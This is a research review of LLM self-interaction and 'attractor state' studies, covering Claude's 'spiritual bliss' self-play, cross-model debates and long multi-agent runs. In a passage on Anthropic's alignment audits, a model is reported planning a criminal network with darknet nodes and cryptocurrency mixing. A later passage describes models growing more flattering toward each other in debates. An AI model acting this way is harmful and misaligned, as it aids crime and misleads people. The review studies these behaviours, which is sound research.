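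A model's default subject depends heavily on how researchers prompt it. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, generated 256,000 texts from 16 open models, using 36 openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a bare punctuation mark. They left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks a text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The most common subjects differed between model families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time, Llama tended towards literature, DeepSeek produced more religious text than the others, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice questions.

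None of this resembles the contemplative essays, and when Kwon and Zou restored the template, the models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss. GPT-OSS's programming may be related to the projects of GPT-5 and o3, which come from the same company, but the set-ups are so different that this is no more than a suggestion. In both studies, strong preferences for certain subjects show up in the first output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a similar result with eight underspecified prompts. Across 50 completions of each, an instruction-trained model chose from fewer topics than the base model did, in every domain.

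### Different tools, different pastimes

Szeider's agents had a notebook and a correspondent but could not run code or look anything up, and writing about oneself is one of the easier things to do under those limits. Wang and colleagues tested agents with more tools in the second half of their experiment. They told the same 20 models, "You have some free time," and gave them a fresh computer environment with a command line, web search and a tool for ending the session. Each model had 20 sessions of up to ten turns.

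The models no longer shared a contemplative tone, and their behavior differed. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to produce mathematical pictures, including Mandelbrot sets and the Game of Life, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The tools confused some weaker models, which quit early. The more capable models took more turns and covered more distinct topics within a session, so their topics broadened rather than narrowed, at least over ten turns.

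The comparison with Szeider's runs is limited by several differences. Opus 4.6 is a later model than Opus 4.1, the instruction is different, and a session that the agent can end differs from a loop that always restarts. But the essays and the tool sessions came from the same models, and changing the tools and the wording together was enough to replace reflection with graphics and news. Claude Opus therefore doesn't always turn to philosophy when it has no task. The Game of Life appears in both studies, though the agent used it as a metaphor for its own intentions in one and drew it in the other.

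An agent with a different standing instruction behaved differently again. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In each run, it had to start by setting itself a task, then solve it and save a summary to a file that later runs could read. Its instruction encouraged curiosity, and it could read and write files and execute code. Each run started with an empty message history, but the agent's earlier files remained.

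When the agent chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data. The agent produced no philosophy, though telling a code-writing model to produce a task may leave little room for anything else. It could find and read its own source code without connecting the code to itself. The wording of the instruction also made a large difference, since the agent explored its files only if encouraged to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones.

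The agent repeated itself because it sometimes failed to record that it had completed a task, or recorded the result without the task, and so set itself the same task in the next run. The tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. The agent adjusted its next task in response to user feedback but didn't save the advice, so the effect soon wore off. An agent that repeats a task because it forgot doing it differs from one that stays on a theme because of its growing history, although the two could look identical in a chart of similarity over time. The observations are all qualitative, with no count of how often each failure occurred.

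### Beyond ten cycles

A model could begin with projects and drift into something else once it runs out of them, and a ten-cycle run would not show this. Szeider names the short duration as a limitation, and it also applies to the ten-turn sessions of 2026. Kong and colleagues saw an early levelling-off in a single model's much longer output, which suggests that first dispositions may last, but they tracked distances rather than themes.

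The other reports on single agents are mostly informal. *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?* (Strix, 2025), a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, describes a model that had an open-ended prompt and no new input and slowly collapsed into the same phrases, sometimes the exact same tokens. *The Container That Forgot to Stop* describes a 37-day unsupervised run in which an agent fell into rapid, repetitive posting. The agent identified and documented the loop, but the correction didn't carry over to everything it did on the same platform. Its check for stagnation recorded only whether it was acting, so repetition counted as progress. These are anecdotes about single systems, and they describe verbatim or near-verbatim looping more than a settled theme.

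*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), the longest formal deployment, ran six agents without assigned tasks for about twelve weeks. It found that the agents grew into distinct individuals, but they had people, websites and a budget to respond to.

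## What two copies of one model talk about

A lone agent with no task has only its own notes to respond to. In self-play each copy gets a reply at every turn, which ought to give it more to work with, but the reply comes from the same weights and tends to share its interests. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model.)

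### Consciousness, gratitude, silence

Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4, gave them minimal instructions such as "You have complete freedom", and counted the words in 200 conversations of 30 turns. In 90–100% of interactions, the copies quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. Some also discussed how AIs communicate with each other, or wrote fiction together. The copies then thanked each other profusely and their writing became spiritual or poetic. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji, or messages of blank space. The copies drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned gods or other supernatural beings. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

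In the conversation Anthropic gives as representative, one copy opens by suggesting that they compare their experiences as AI models, and the other asks how each of them handles ambiguity. By the middle, one praises the other's last message and writes that they have traced "a perfect arc from uncertainty to cosmic participation". The other agrees and adds a comparison with holograms. Near the end they trade "Namaste" and folded-hands emoji, then stage directions such as "[Perfect stillness]". In these excerpts, neither copy disagrees or asks for an example.

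The counts show which parts of this pattern the conversations shared:

| Word or emoji | Share of transcripts | Average uses per transcript | Most uses in one transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 100% | 95.7 | 553 |
| "eternal" | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 |
| "love" | 95% | 52.8 | 411 |
| Dizzy star 💫 | 65.5% | 29.5 | 511 |
| Folded hands 🙏 | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 |
| Spiral 🌀 | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

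"Consciousness" came up about three times per turn on average. Anthropic gives no baseline from other conversations, and several of its top twelve words, such as "every", "always" and "feel", would appear in almost any long exchange. But "eternal" was in 199 of the 200 transcripts and "dance" was in 198, and neither word is that common in ordinary conversation.

The copies reliably reached the same subject, but the emoji they ended with varied much more from run to run. The spiral emoji appeared an average of 15 times per transcript across 200 transcripts, or about 3,000 times in total. A single transcript contained 2,725 of them, a number Anthropic says is not a typo. The other 199 averaged between one and two.

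When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any point, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual language, emoji and silence. The early and late parts of the pattern therefore probably have different causes. Consciousness comes up whether or not the copies can leave, whereas the late part appears mainly when a conversation has to continue for another 20 turns or so past its natural end. This doesn't explain why Opus 4 filled those turns with mysticism rather than, say, small talk.

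### The same ending during assigned work

The 200 conversations all began with much the same invitation. They show that the range of topics narrows during a run and that repeated runs settle on similar themes. This is enough to establish thematic convergence, but an attractor must also draw in conversations that start differently. Anthropic's automated audits provide some evidence that this happens. The audits tested the model's alignment and its corrigibility (its willingness to accept correction) by giving it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Anthropic found that the model entered the blissful state within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions.

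In one audit, an automated auditor tried to elicit dangerous reward-seeking from Opus 4. The model began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes, cryptocurrency mixing and dead drops. Later it wrote that by fully understanding the system "we've fulfilled its purpose". It finished with single characters meaning "one", "nothingness" and "emptiness", followed by a title of the Buddha.

The audits began very differently from an invitation to talk freely, so Opus 4 can evidently reach the state from very different starting points. But about 87% of the audits ended without reaching it. Opus 4 tended strongly towards the state when it had no task, and less strongly when it had one. Anthropic says it observed no other comparable state and did not intentionally train for this one.

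The blissful state was probably rare in ordinary use. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between early users and an intermediate version of Opus 4, and found signs of extreme happiness or joy in 0.71%. That figure probably includes any conversations that reached the blissful state. People also interrupt, change the subject and leave, which may keep conversations from reaching it.

Anthropic also showed the transcripts to Opus 4 and asked it to comment on them. Its response expressed wonder and concluded that such interactions should continue. This response adds little evidence, since a model that tends to write this way is also likely to respond approvingly to the result.

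### How the theme changed in later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview repeated the experiment on a range of models, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The opening instruction was some variant of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Most common topic | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
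| Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single-emoji exchanges (66%) |
| Opus 4.6 | Performative aspects of the exchange (46%) | Single-emoji exchanges (57%) |
| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to conclude (55%) |

Consciousness was also the most common topic for Opus 4. Anthropic shows this in a chart but gives no percentage in the text. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary, puts it at about 35%. The 90–100% reported in 2025 is not directly comparable, because it covers every conversation that turned to consciousness or the models' own existence, while the newer figure counts only conversations where consciousness was the dominant topic.

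By the same measure, consciousness dominates fewer than 5% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The subject has changed less than this suggests, because Mythos Preview's "uncertainty" is mostly uncertainty about its own experience. In the sample opening, it asks the other copy "What's your experience like right now?" and requests an unrehearsed answer. In Opus 4's sample opening, it asks what kind of consciousness or experience the other copy has. A reader could reasonably label either opening "uncertainty" or "consciousness", and Anthropic doesn't explain how it assigned the labels. The performative side of the exchange and the conversation itself are also closely related subjects. In every generation, copies with nothing to do seem to talk mostly about themselves and the fact that they are talking.

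Copies of Opus 4 celebrated their consciousness, while copies of the later Mythos Preview question whether their reports of experience are sincere. In one conversation, a copy writes that it is suspicious of the "smoothness" of its own sentences about uncertainty.

The endings changed more clearly. Anthropic defines the blissful ending as long runs of all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and finds none of it from the 4.5 generation onward. The average number of emoji per conversation was 1,306 for Opus 4.1, 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5. The models still had difficulty stopping. Two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together, then tried to say goodbye. One promised to let any further symbol be the last word. The other thanked it and agreed that this would be the last word, but the next message was a turtle emoji.

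Like the project-builders in Szeider's study, some pairs began by inventing a small task, but the structure faded within a few turns. Anthropic leaves open whether these differences between models are personalities or trained habits of style.

In another test in the same card, a user sent "hi" over and over, which helps separate the effect of an empty conversation from the effect of talking to a copy. In informal one-off trials, Opus 4 responded with fun facts about each number and Opus 4.6 with musical parodies. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on a larger scale and found that, after about seven confused turns, the model usually picked some way to entertain itself and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns. One story had eleven animals on a quest against "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi".

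Although the user in this test supplied almost no information, the models didn't settle into discussing their own consciousness. Their stories did often touch on loneliness or a wish to be heard. So a lack of new input isn't enough to produce the self-play themes, which seem to require a partner who takes up the subject or an instruction that invites it. Replies shrank to single symbols in both settings, however.

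Three of Anthropic's more recent cards have no section on self-interactions: the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 report a score for "spiritual behavior" in automated audits, which covers unprompted prayer, mantras and spiritual proclamations about the cosmos. On the welfare measures that include this score, Opus 4.8 was similar to other recent models, and Anthropic found no meaningful variation among the models it compared with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1. The scores run from 1 to 10 and are averages over thousands of investigations, so they can't be compared with the 13% for Opus 4. A few extreme runs could also go unnoticed in a low average.

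### GPT-5.2 builds, Claude examines itself

The findings so far concern only one company's models. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, published in February 2026 by a researcher in MATS, a training programme for work on AI safety, compared models from different developers. Each model talked to a copy of itself for 30 turns, starting from each of five opening messages, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" The system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, was "You are a helpful assistant". Each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way whichever opening message was used, but the endings differed between models.

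Copies of GPT-5.2 built things in their conversations. In one, they designed a career-planning template called a "Growth Contract". By version 3.1, each was behaving like an assistant with a client, asking the other for the job details needed to fill it in. One pointed out that it had no job. The other eventually made one up, answering "engineering" and listing four possible projects, one with a target of 30% fewer support tickets.

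Grok's conversations became what the post calls word salad, strings of cosmic and mathematical terms such as "fractal-echo-twin". Claude Opus 4.5 got less stuck than the others. One copy disclaimed any secret inner life, and the other called this "a curiously specific denial". After several turns on whether their self-awareness was a performance, they agreed that they had reached a natural end and exchanged empty messages. Then one remarked that exchanging silence was itself a loop, and they went back to saying goodbye. Different experimenters, at Anthropic, found that Opus 4.6 similarly dwells on the performative aspects of such exchanges.

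This partly matches Szeider's single-agent runs, in which GPT-5 built projects and Opus 4.1 philosophised about itself, but those were earlier models in a different kind of loop. The open model OLMo had no characteristic theme. It covered varied topics and sometimes fell into loops of repeated farewells.

The differences between the models don't come only from how much they repeated themselves. A reader measured repetition by compressing the published conversation files with brotli, a program similar to gzip. The files for GPT-5.2 shrank by factors of 10.9 and 11.8 in two batches, those for Opus 4.5 by 11.7, and those for Grok 4.1 Fast by 12.5 and 15.5. The files for Trinity Large, an Arcee AI model that fell into verbatim repetition, shrank by a factor of 57. The gap between Grok's two batches is about as large as the gap between Grok and the other two models. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are almost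 the same by this measure, although GPT-5.2 was drafting contracts and Opus 4.5 was doubting its own sincerity.

### Changing the prompt

The most useful part of the comparison is a series of attempts to steer the models away from their usual course of conversation. In the first, two copies of GPT-5.2 received a seed instruction to talk about climbing. They began with ordinary questions about bouldering and skill levels. Each copy offered to tailor a plan for the other, and they moved on to why one gym's grades don't match another's. Then they drafted one-line scripts for defusing arguments about grades. By the end they were repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" to each other.

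The conversation was still about climbing when GPT-5.2 fell back into its habit of turning a conversation into a deliverable, then began looping verbatim. The post presents this as the attractor reasserting itself, but the model returned to a way of conducting the conversation, not to a topic. Ko and Geiping likewise found endpoints that depend more on the model than on the debate topic.

In another variation, one copy had instructions to play a human user, which should have made the conversation more like normal use. One Grok copy, playing a bored office worker, asked for help with pivot tables. Several turns later, the two copies were shouting in capitals about fantasy football, a boss fight in the video game Elden Ring, and beer. The two Claude copies thanked each other, exchanged hearts, and said goodbye several times before the one playing the user narrated closing the laptop. The human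 role completely changed what the Grok copies talked about, but they were still agitated, and the Claude copies still said long farewells.

The third variation used a new system prompt that banned GPT-5.2's habits (frameworks, version numbers, code, decision trees, discussion of AI and heavy formatting) and asked for natural conversation. With an open seed, the copies started on why a full calendar can still feel unsatisfying. By turn 22, one was asking the other to pick two words from a menu so that it could prescribe a ten-minute task. The final turn was a set of rules for writing a rough paragraph, including which words to avoid. The theme did return in this variation, since the copies moved from a remark about busy days to another procedure and followed the wording of the ban more closely than its intent.

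Combining the ban with the climbing seed worked much better. In three runs the copies stayed on climbing and discussed it in close physical detail, such as which foot slips first, how to turn the hips, and when to stop correcting and move. According to the post, GPT-5.2's engineering manner shows even here, in how carefully the copies trace one failure to the next. That reading is hard to test, because people normally discuss why a climber falls when they talk about climbing. The plainer conclusion is that a concrete subject and an explicit ban together kept the conversation on topic for 30 turns, while neither alone prevented a collapse into scripts or procedures.

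### Doubts about the comparison

The comparison used only five seeds, whereas Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model. One odd case shows the risk of such a small sample. Near the end of a conversation between two copies of Opus 4.5, one copy output the marker that opens a user turn, declared the conversation finished, and claimed to have been a human facilitator all along. A reader suspected a formatting slip rather than an attractor, and noted that the conversation would have continued if it hadn't hit the 30-turn limit. The author replied that this had happened only once, that there were few seeds, and that the model identified itself as Claude when asked directly.

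The same reader raised a more serious problem. In the published Opus 4.5 transcripts, both copies seem to treat the conversation as one between two AIs from the start. The system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" doesn't include that information, so the reader asked whether the runs had used a different prompt that was in the code but switched off. The author addressed the other questions but not this one. The answer matters because a prompt that identified the other speaker as an AI would give each copy an obvious reason to discuss being an AI.

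The reader added that, without such a hint, Claude models often struggle to accept that they are talking to another Claude. A personal blog post, *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, describes this difficulty. Some pairs of Claude copies began in a standoff, each copy insisting that only one of them could be Claude. Others quickly accepted that they were probably two AIs and addressed whoever had set up the experiment. In both cases, the conversations later settled into one of a few patterns.

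One reader found all five seeds "vaguely hippie-ish", thought they might be encouraging the spiritual material, and suggested a clinical description of the test instead. The author had been slightly worried about this too, but expected the wording to have only a modest effect, since GPT-5.2 had behaved similarly with the climbing seed. The comparison with Opus 4 is a better answer, because two of the five seeds closely match the instructions that Anthropic gave it in 2025, "You have complete freedom" and "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". With these, Opus 4 arrived at cosmic unity and GPT-5.2 at governance of career plans. The invitation may well have encouraged Opus 4, but it can't explain why the two models differed.

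All five seeds still invite the models to talk freely, and other openings can lead to different topics. Readers who tried OpenAI's older GPT-4o with open prompts got dull conversations. One received page after page on stakeholder engagement in education, and another ran about 30 conversations that mostly ended in repeated bullet points about technology and AI. The first reader also reported that GPT-4o rarely takes on a mystical persona in a test, but that two copies that have done so reliably drift into solemn talk of stillness and sanctuary. If these informal reports are right, GPT-4o has at least two basins, and a study with only open seeds would find just one of them.

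*Mapping LLM attractor states*, a post inspired by the Claude results, did use a wide range of beginnings, though without self-play. The author gave DeepSeek v3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs and, after each one, asked it to describe which part of the conversation felt "most alive right now". Embeddings of the answers fell into five clusters, and a simple classifier predicted the cluster from the conversation moderately well, with a kappa of about 0.5 (zero is chance and one is perfect). About a fifth of the conversations bordered on pornography, which accounts for a cluster that the author labelled "sensual / embodied".

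These clusters are not attractors as defined here, because the model answers one question once and nothing repeats. Its answer also depends heavily on the conversation it has just read. A commenter objected that the question's emotive wording could be creating the clusters, and proposed asking the model to describe its current processing state instead. If the clusters disappeared with the new wording, they would reflect the question and the chat logs more than any stable feature of DeepSeek.

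## What happens when several agents or different models interact

Two copies of one model share the same habits, so when they settle on a theme, it is hard to tell whether they influenced each other or would each have reached it anyway. Pairing different models helps to separate these possibilities. A model that only follows its own habits should settle on much the same theme with any partner, so a different theme with a different partner suggests influence.

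### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping chose 20 controversial topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. They told each speaker that it was in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and that it "intrinsically" held the viewpoint they had assigned it. One speaker was for the proposal and one against, and a neutral message opened the debate.

In self-play, the replies of different models started out close together and then separated, each model moving towards an end region that Ko and Geiping describe as specific to the model rather than the topic. The regions overlap considerably (the silhouette score was only 0.066), so they are better thought of as tendencies than as distinct clusters. Ko and Geiping repeated self-play with two neutral "discussants" to check whether arguing opposite sides had created the regions, and the paths still separated by model. They show the results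 of this check and the one with repeated seeds only as plots, with no number for the separation, but the results make the assigned roles an unlikely cause.

In one transcript, two copies of Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, debated violent video games and ended by repeating slogans word for word. Copies of GPT-4.1 nano, debating phones in schools, settled into near-identical paraphrases about responsible citizenship. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, debating New Year's resolutions, began to monitor the conversation itself, and one wrote "I need to gently interrupt this pattern". Claude Opus 4.5, which ran for only ten turns for cost reasons, finished with lines such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." Ko and Geiping selected these examples, so the examples don't show how often each ending occurs. The Opus debate began with a policy question and assigned sides, but it ended much like the quieter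 endings of Claude conversations that begin with an invitation to talk freely.

### Who moves towards whom

For mixed play, Ko and Geiping compare the end of each debate with what the same models did in self-play on the same topic. Let $s_A$ be the embedding of model A's last reply in self-play, and $m_{A|B}$ the embedding of its last reply when debating model B. Contraction is the share of the distance between two models that disappears when they debate each other:

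$$C_{AB} = 1 - \frac{\|m_{A|B} - m_{B|A}\|}{\|s_A - s_B\|}$$

Contraction doesn't show which of the two models moved. For that, they draw a line from $s_A$ to $s_B$ and measure how far along it A has travelled. This is A's partnerward pull:

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\|s_B - s_A\|^2}$$

A pull of 0 means A hasn't moved towards B's usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means A has reached it. The dominance of A over B is the difference between the two pulls, $\alpha_{B|A} - \alpha_{A|B}$, which is positive when B moves further towards A's usual endpoint than A moves towards B's.

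Suppose A's self-play endpoint is at (0, 0) on a flat map and B's is at (10, 0). They debate, and A ends at (3, 4) and B at (9, 4). A's pull is 0.3 and B's is 0.1, so B dominates A by 0.2. They are now 6 units apart instead of 10, a contraction of 40%. Both have also moved 4 units sideways, which the pulls don't measure.

Contraction averaged 23.6% over 17 pairings. It ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash, which ended very slightly further apart than in self-play. Only 16 of the pairings are distinct, because Grok and Qwen appear twice, once in each order. The two orders gave similar results, with contraction of 9.0% and 11.7% and Qwen dominating by 0.23 and 0.26.

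| Model | Average partnerward pull | Spread of its self-play endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.384 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.375 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.072 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.143 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.138 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.300 |

Claude Haiku moved least, and it clearly dominated four of its five partners. The difference between it and the fifth, Qwen, was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but this is weak evidence that it is especially malleable, because its only partner was GPT-4o mini, a model from the same company.

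The ranking has another problem, because a model would have a positive pull even if its partner had no influence. Two debates on the same topic rarely end in exactly the same place, so each self-play endpoint lies some distance from the middle of the model's region. A new debate will on average end nearer the middle, and in a space with many dimensions part of that movement counts as movement towards the partner. This alone would produce a pull of roughly the model's run-to-run spread divided by the squared distance between the two self-play endpoints. Ko and Geiping don't report run-to-run spread, but it can't be larger than the total spread in the table.

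For GPT-4.1 nano, this gives a ceiling of about 0.55, not far below its measured pull of 0.665. Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's dominance over GPT-4.1 nano (0.364) could have the same cause. Contraction doesn't share this bias, so the two models did end much closer together, but it is unclear which of them moved more. The result for Claude Haiku is much more reliable. Its endpoints are more scattered than those of Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, so the bias should have made it look easier to move than they are, yet it dominated both by about 0.5.

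The average pull is about 0.46, so two models would almost meet in the middle if they moved only along the line between their endpoints. They stay apart because they also drift sideways, by an average of 0.82 of the line's length. Most of this drift isn't due to the partner, since the sideways distance was still 0.75 when Ko and Geiping replaced a model's mixed-play endpoint with its self-play endpoint from a different topic.

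### What passes from one model to another

To find out how the movement shows up in the text, Ko and Geiping had a judge model score each turn from 0 to 1 for traits such as flattery, agreement and commentary on the conversation. Debating Claude Haiku raised a partner's score for such commentary by 0.15 on average, while no other model raised it by more than 0.04. In a debate about banning phones, Haiku asked whether the two speakers had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation as well. Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini made their partners more flattering instead. A debate on school uniforms between two of them ended with each calling the other's commitment inspiring.

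Speakers whose manner became more alike didn't always come to agree. After every turn, each speaker rated its own position from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, and GPT sometimes drifted towards the side it was meant to oppose. Grok kept a strong position throughout.

The transfer of commentary also shows how a theme could spread, since one speaker is enough to start turning a debate about phones into a debate about the debate. Ko and Geiping didn't measure how often the subject changed in this way.

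### A thousand rounds without a topic

Kong and colleagues let their agents run far longer and gave them no topic. Their main experiment has 15 runs of 1,000 rounds, three for each of five models. The recent models are Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and the older ones are Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-mini. In each group of three copies of a model, a referee model reads every message and decides whether to pass it to the other two copies, which then react. The agents never see the referee's own words.

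The average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.192. Most of this movement came early. Over the second half of the runs, the distance rose by only about 0.001 per hundred rounds, which is indistinguishable from no change. A curve fitted to the first 50 rounds of a run predicted its distance in the last 50 with an average error of 0.06.

Variety of meaning fell slightly. The normalised Vendi Score dropped by 0.020 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.038), from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third. The score came from samples of ten snippets, so this is a fall from about 7.2 distinct meanings to about 7.0.

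The topic model shows a larger change. Between the first and last hundred rounds, the effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch fell from 2.38 to 1.65, and the leading topic's share rose from 71% to 84%. This is better evidence of thematic narrowing than the Vendi Score, partly because 16-token snippets are too short to contain much of a theme.

Vocabulary kept growing, but more and more slowly. Agents introduced 4.7 new words per hundred in the first 200 rounds and 0.7 per hundred in the last 200. Drawing words at random from each run's own word frequencies would have given 4.5 and 0.35, so in the last 200 rounds the agents introduced new words at about twice the rate expected by chance.

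Ko and Geiping seem to report the reverse. In their debates, each reply used a less varied vocabulary and successive replies shared more wording, but the replies' similarity in meaning stayed flat or fell. The two findings about words are compatible, because a running total of different words can only grow, even if each message uses fewer of them. The findings about meaning are harder to compare, because Ko and Geiping looked at consecutive replies within 20 turns, while Kong and colleagues found that topics narrowed over hundreds of rounds.

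### The comparison with Reddit

In the comparison with general Reddit threads, people may simply have been discussing more varied questions than the agents, so Kong and colleagues ran a smaller, matched test. They gave each of six questions from the forum r/AskReddit to groups of three agents, then compared 20,000 tokens of the agents' discussion with 20,000 tokens of the human replies.

People moved further from the opening than the agents did, with an average distance of 0.507 compared with 0.367. The gap in variety was wider, with a normalised Vendi Score of 0.562 for people and 0.249 for agents. In a set of 20 chunks of text, those scores correspond to about 11 distinct meanings for people and 5 for agents. Over the discussion, the human score rose slightly, by 0.025, while the agents' score fell by 0.015.

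Much of this gap may reflect how many people took part. An AskReddit thread pools short answers from many strangers, plenty of whom reply without reading one another, while the three agents reread their own history. Kong and colleagues adjusted for the number of contributors, which reduced the gap in Vendi Score from 0.313 to 0.225 and widened the interval to between 0.134 and 0.465. But every agent group had three members and the threads had many more, so the adjusted figure relies on extrapolating to what three people would have written. The comparison shows that three agents produce less varied text than a large group of people. A fairer test of whether models converge unusually strongly would compare them with three people talking to each other for hours, who might well become repetitive too.

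### Thirteen attempts to widen the range

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 ways of making the agents range more widely, mostly with three 200-round runs per condition. The table lists the changes that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a dash means there were none.

| What they changed | Models tested | Distance from opening | Distance between runs |
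|---|---|---|---|
| **How the model picks words** | | | |
| Temperature, from 0 to 2 | 4 | Fell in Phi-4 at 2 | Fell in two models at 1.2 and 2 |
| Longer messages (up to 1,500 tokens) | 4 | – | Fell in three models |
| Penalty for resembling recent messages | 1 | – | Fell |
| **What the agents read** | | | |
| Long-term memory switched off | 1 | – | Fell |
| More varied selection of memories | 4 | – | Fell in two models |
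| Six other prompts | 4 | Fell with two prompts | Fell with each prompt in at least one model |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | 1 | – | – |
| **Who takes part** | | | |
| Three different models together | One trio | – | Fell |
| One, five or ten agents | 4 | – | Fell in each model at some size |
| Two other simulation programs | 5 | – | Fell in three of eight tests |
| **The model itself** | | | |
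| "Uncensored" versions | 2 | – | Fell in one |
| Less agreeableness | 1 | – | – |
| Training that rewards difference | 1 | Rose, mostly at the start | Rose |

Some of these interventions were weaker tests than they sound. The unrelated passages changed the course of runs only temporarily, but they appeared briefly in the prompt and never entered the agents' stored memory, so the agents were still mostly rereading their old conversation. The ten-agent groups ran for only 30 rounds, and runs in AgentSociety, one of the alternative programs, lasted 20 rounds.

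The test of agreeableness used Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Kong and colleagues identified the direction in its internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a person's views from disagreeing, and steered the model toward disagreeing. This cut its preference for agreeing answers by 58%, but the conversations stayed as narrow as before. It also made the model awkwardly contrary. When they asked it to confirm that 2 + 2 = 4, its answer began "No, I don't have the ability to disagree". This is some evidence that agreeableness isn't the main cause of the narrowing, but it comes from one small model. The uncensored versions are similarly limited evidence about safety training, because they relax a model's refusals but are made from models that have already been through post-training.

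One prompt gave the agents the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper", with the instruction to "keep conceptual diversity alive". Its runs stayed closer to their openings in two models and closer to each other in three. This is probably because the prompt also described every agent as an expert AI researcher, which gave every run the same subject. For agents with a job to do, keeping to one subject is staying on task, and distance from the opening can't distinguish that from a loss of range.

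Another prompt told agents to treat their memories as a "blacklist" and to change the subject, setting or format in every message. The estimated distance from the opening rose in all four models, by between 0.02 and 0.09. None of these increases was significant on its own, but the typical distance was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so an increase of 0.09 would be large. The result supports the conclusion that nothing worked reliably, but three runs per condition are too few to rule out a useful effect from telling agents to vary their subjects.

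The many falls in the last column also call for caution, because Kong and colleagues compared most interventions on a given model with the same three standard runs. If those runs happened to be unusually far apart, nearly every intervention would appear to bring runs closer together. I would not conclude from the table that longer messages or better memory make agents more alike.

### Why more words can carry less meaning

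Temperature produced the sharpest contrast between vocabulary and meaning. A language model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and the program picks a token with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. A token that is 100 times less likely than the top token at a temperature of 1 is only 10 times less likely at 2. There are tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, so at 2 their combined probability can exceed that of the sensible ones.

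As the temperature rose from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold and GPT-4-mini's about 21-fold. Over the same range, Phi-4's average distance from its opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the distance between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini showed the same pattern. One Phi-4 message from round 2 mixes "Pentagon", "textile", "Tiffany" and "Purdue" with scraps of computer code.

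A text like this is full of new words but has no topic. The next ten rounds use different words and have no topic either, so an embedding model probably places both texts close together, much as mixing many paints tends to give the same brown. Runs generally moved furthest from their openings at moderate temperatures, though this varied by model.

Even at a temperature of 0, separate runs differed, because each began with its own agent names and identifiers. Phi-4's runs differed more at 0 than at the standard setting of 0.9, although the difference between the two settings wasn't significant. Small differences at the start can evidently make runs diverge even when the choice of words isn't random.

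### What happened when they rewarded difference

The most direct attempt was to train a model to be different. At each step, the open model Qwen-7B wrote six possible replies, and a scoring rule rewarded those that were unlike what had come before:

$$r = 0.7\,\log(1 - s_{\text{recent}}) + 0.3\,\log(1 - s_{\text{opening}})$$

Here $s_{\text{recent}}$ is a reply's similarity to the last two rounds and to the other agents' current messages, and $s_{\text{opening}}$ is its similarity to the first three rounds. A small constant inside each logarithm keeps it finite. Training then made replies with above-average rewards more likely. A separate penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

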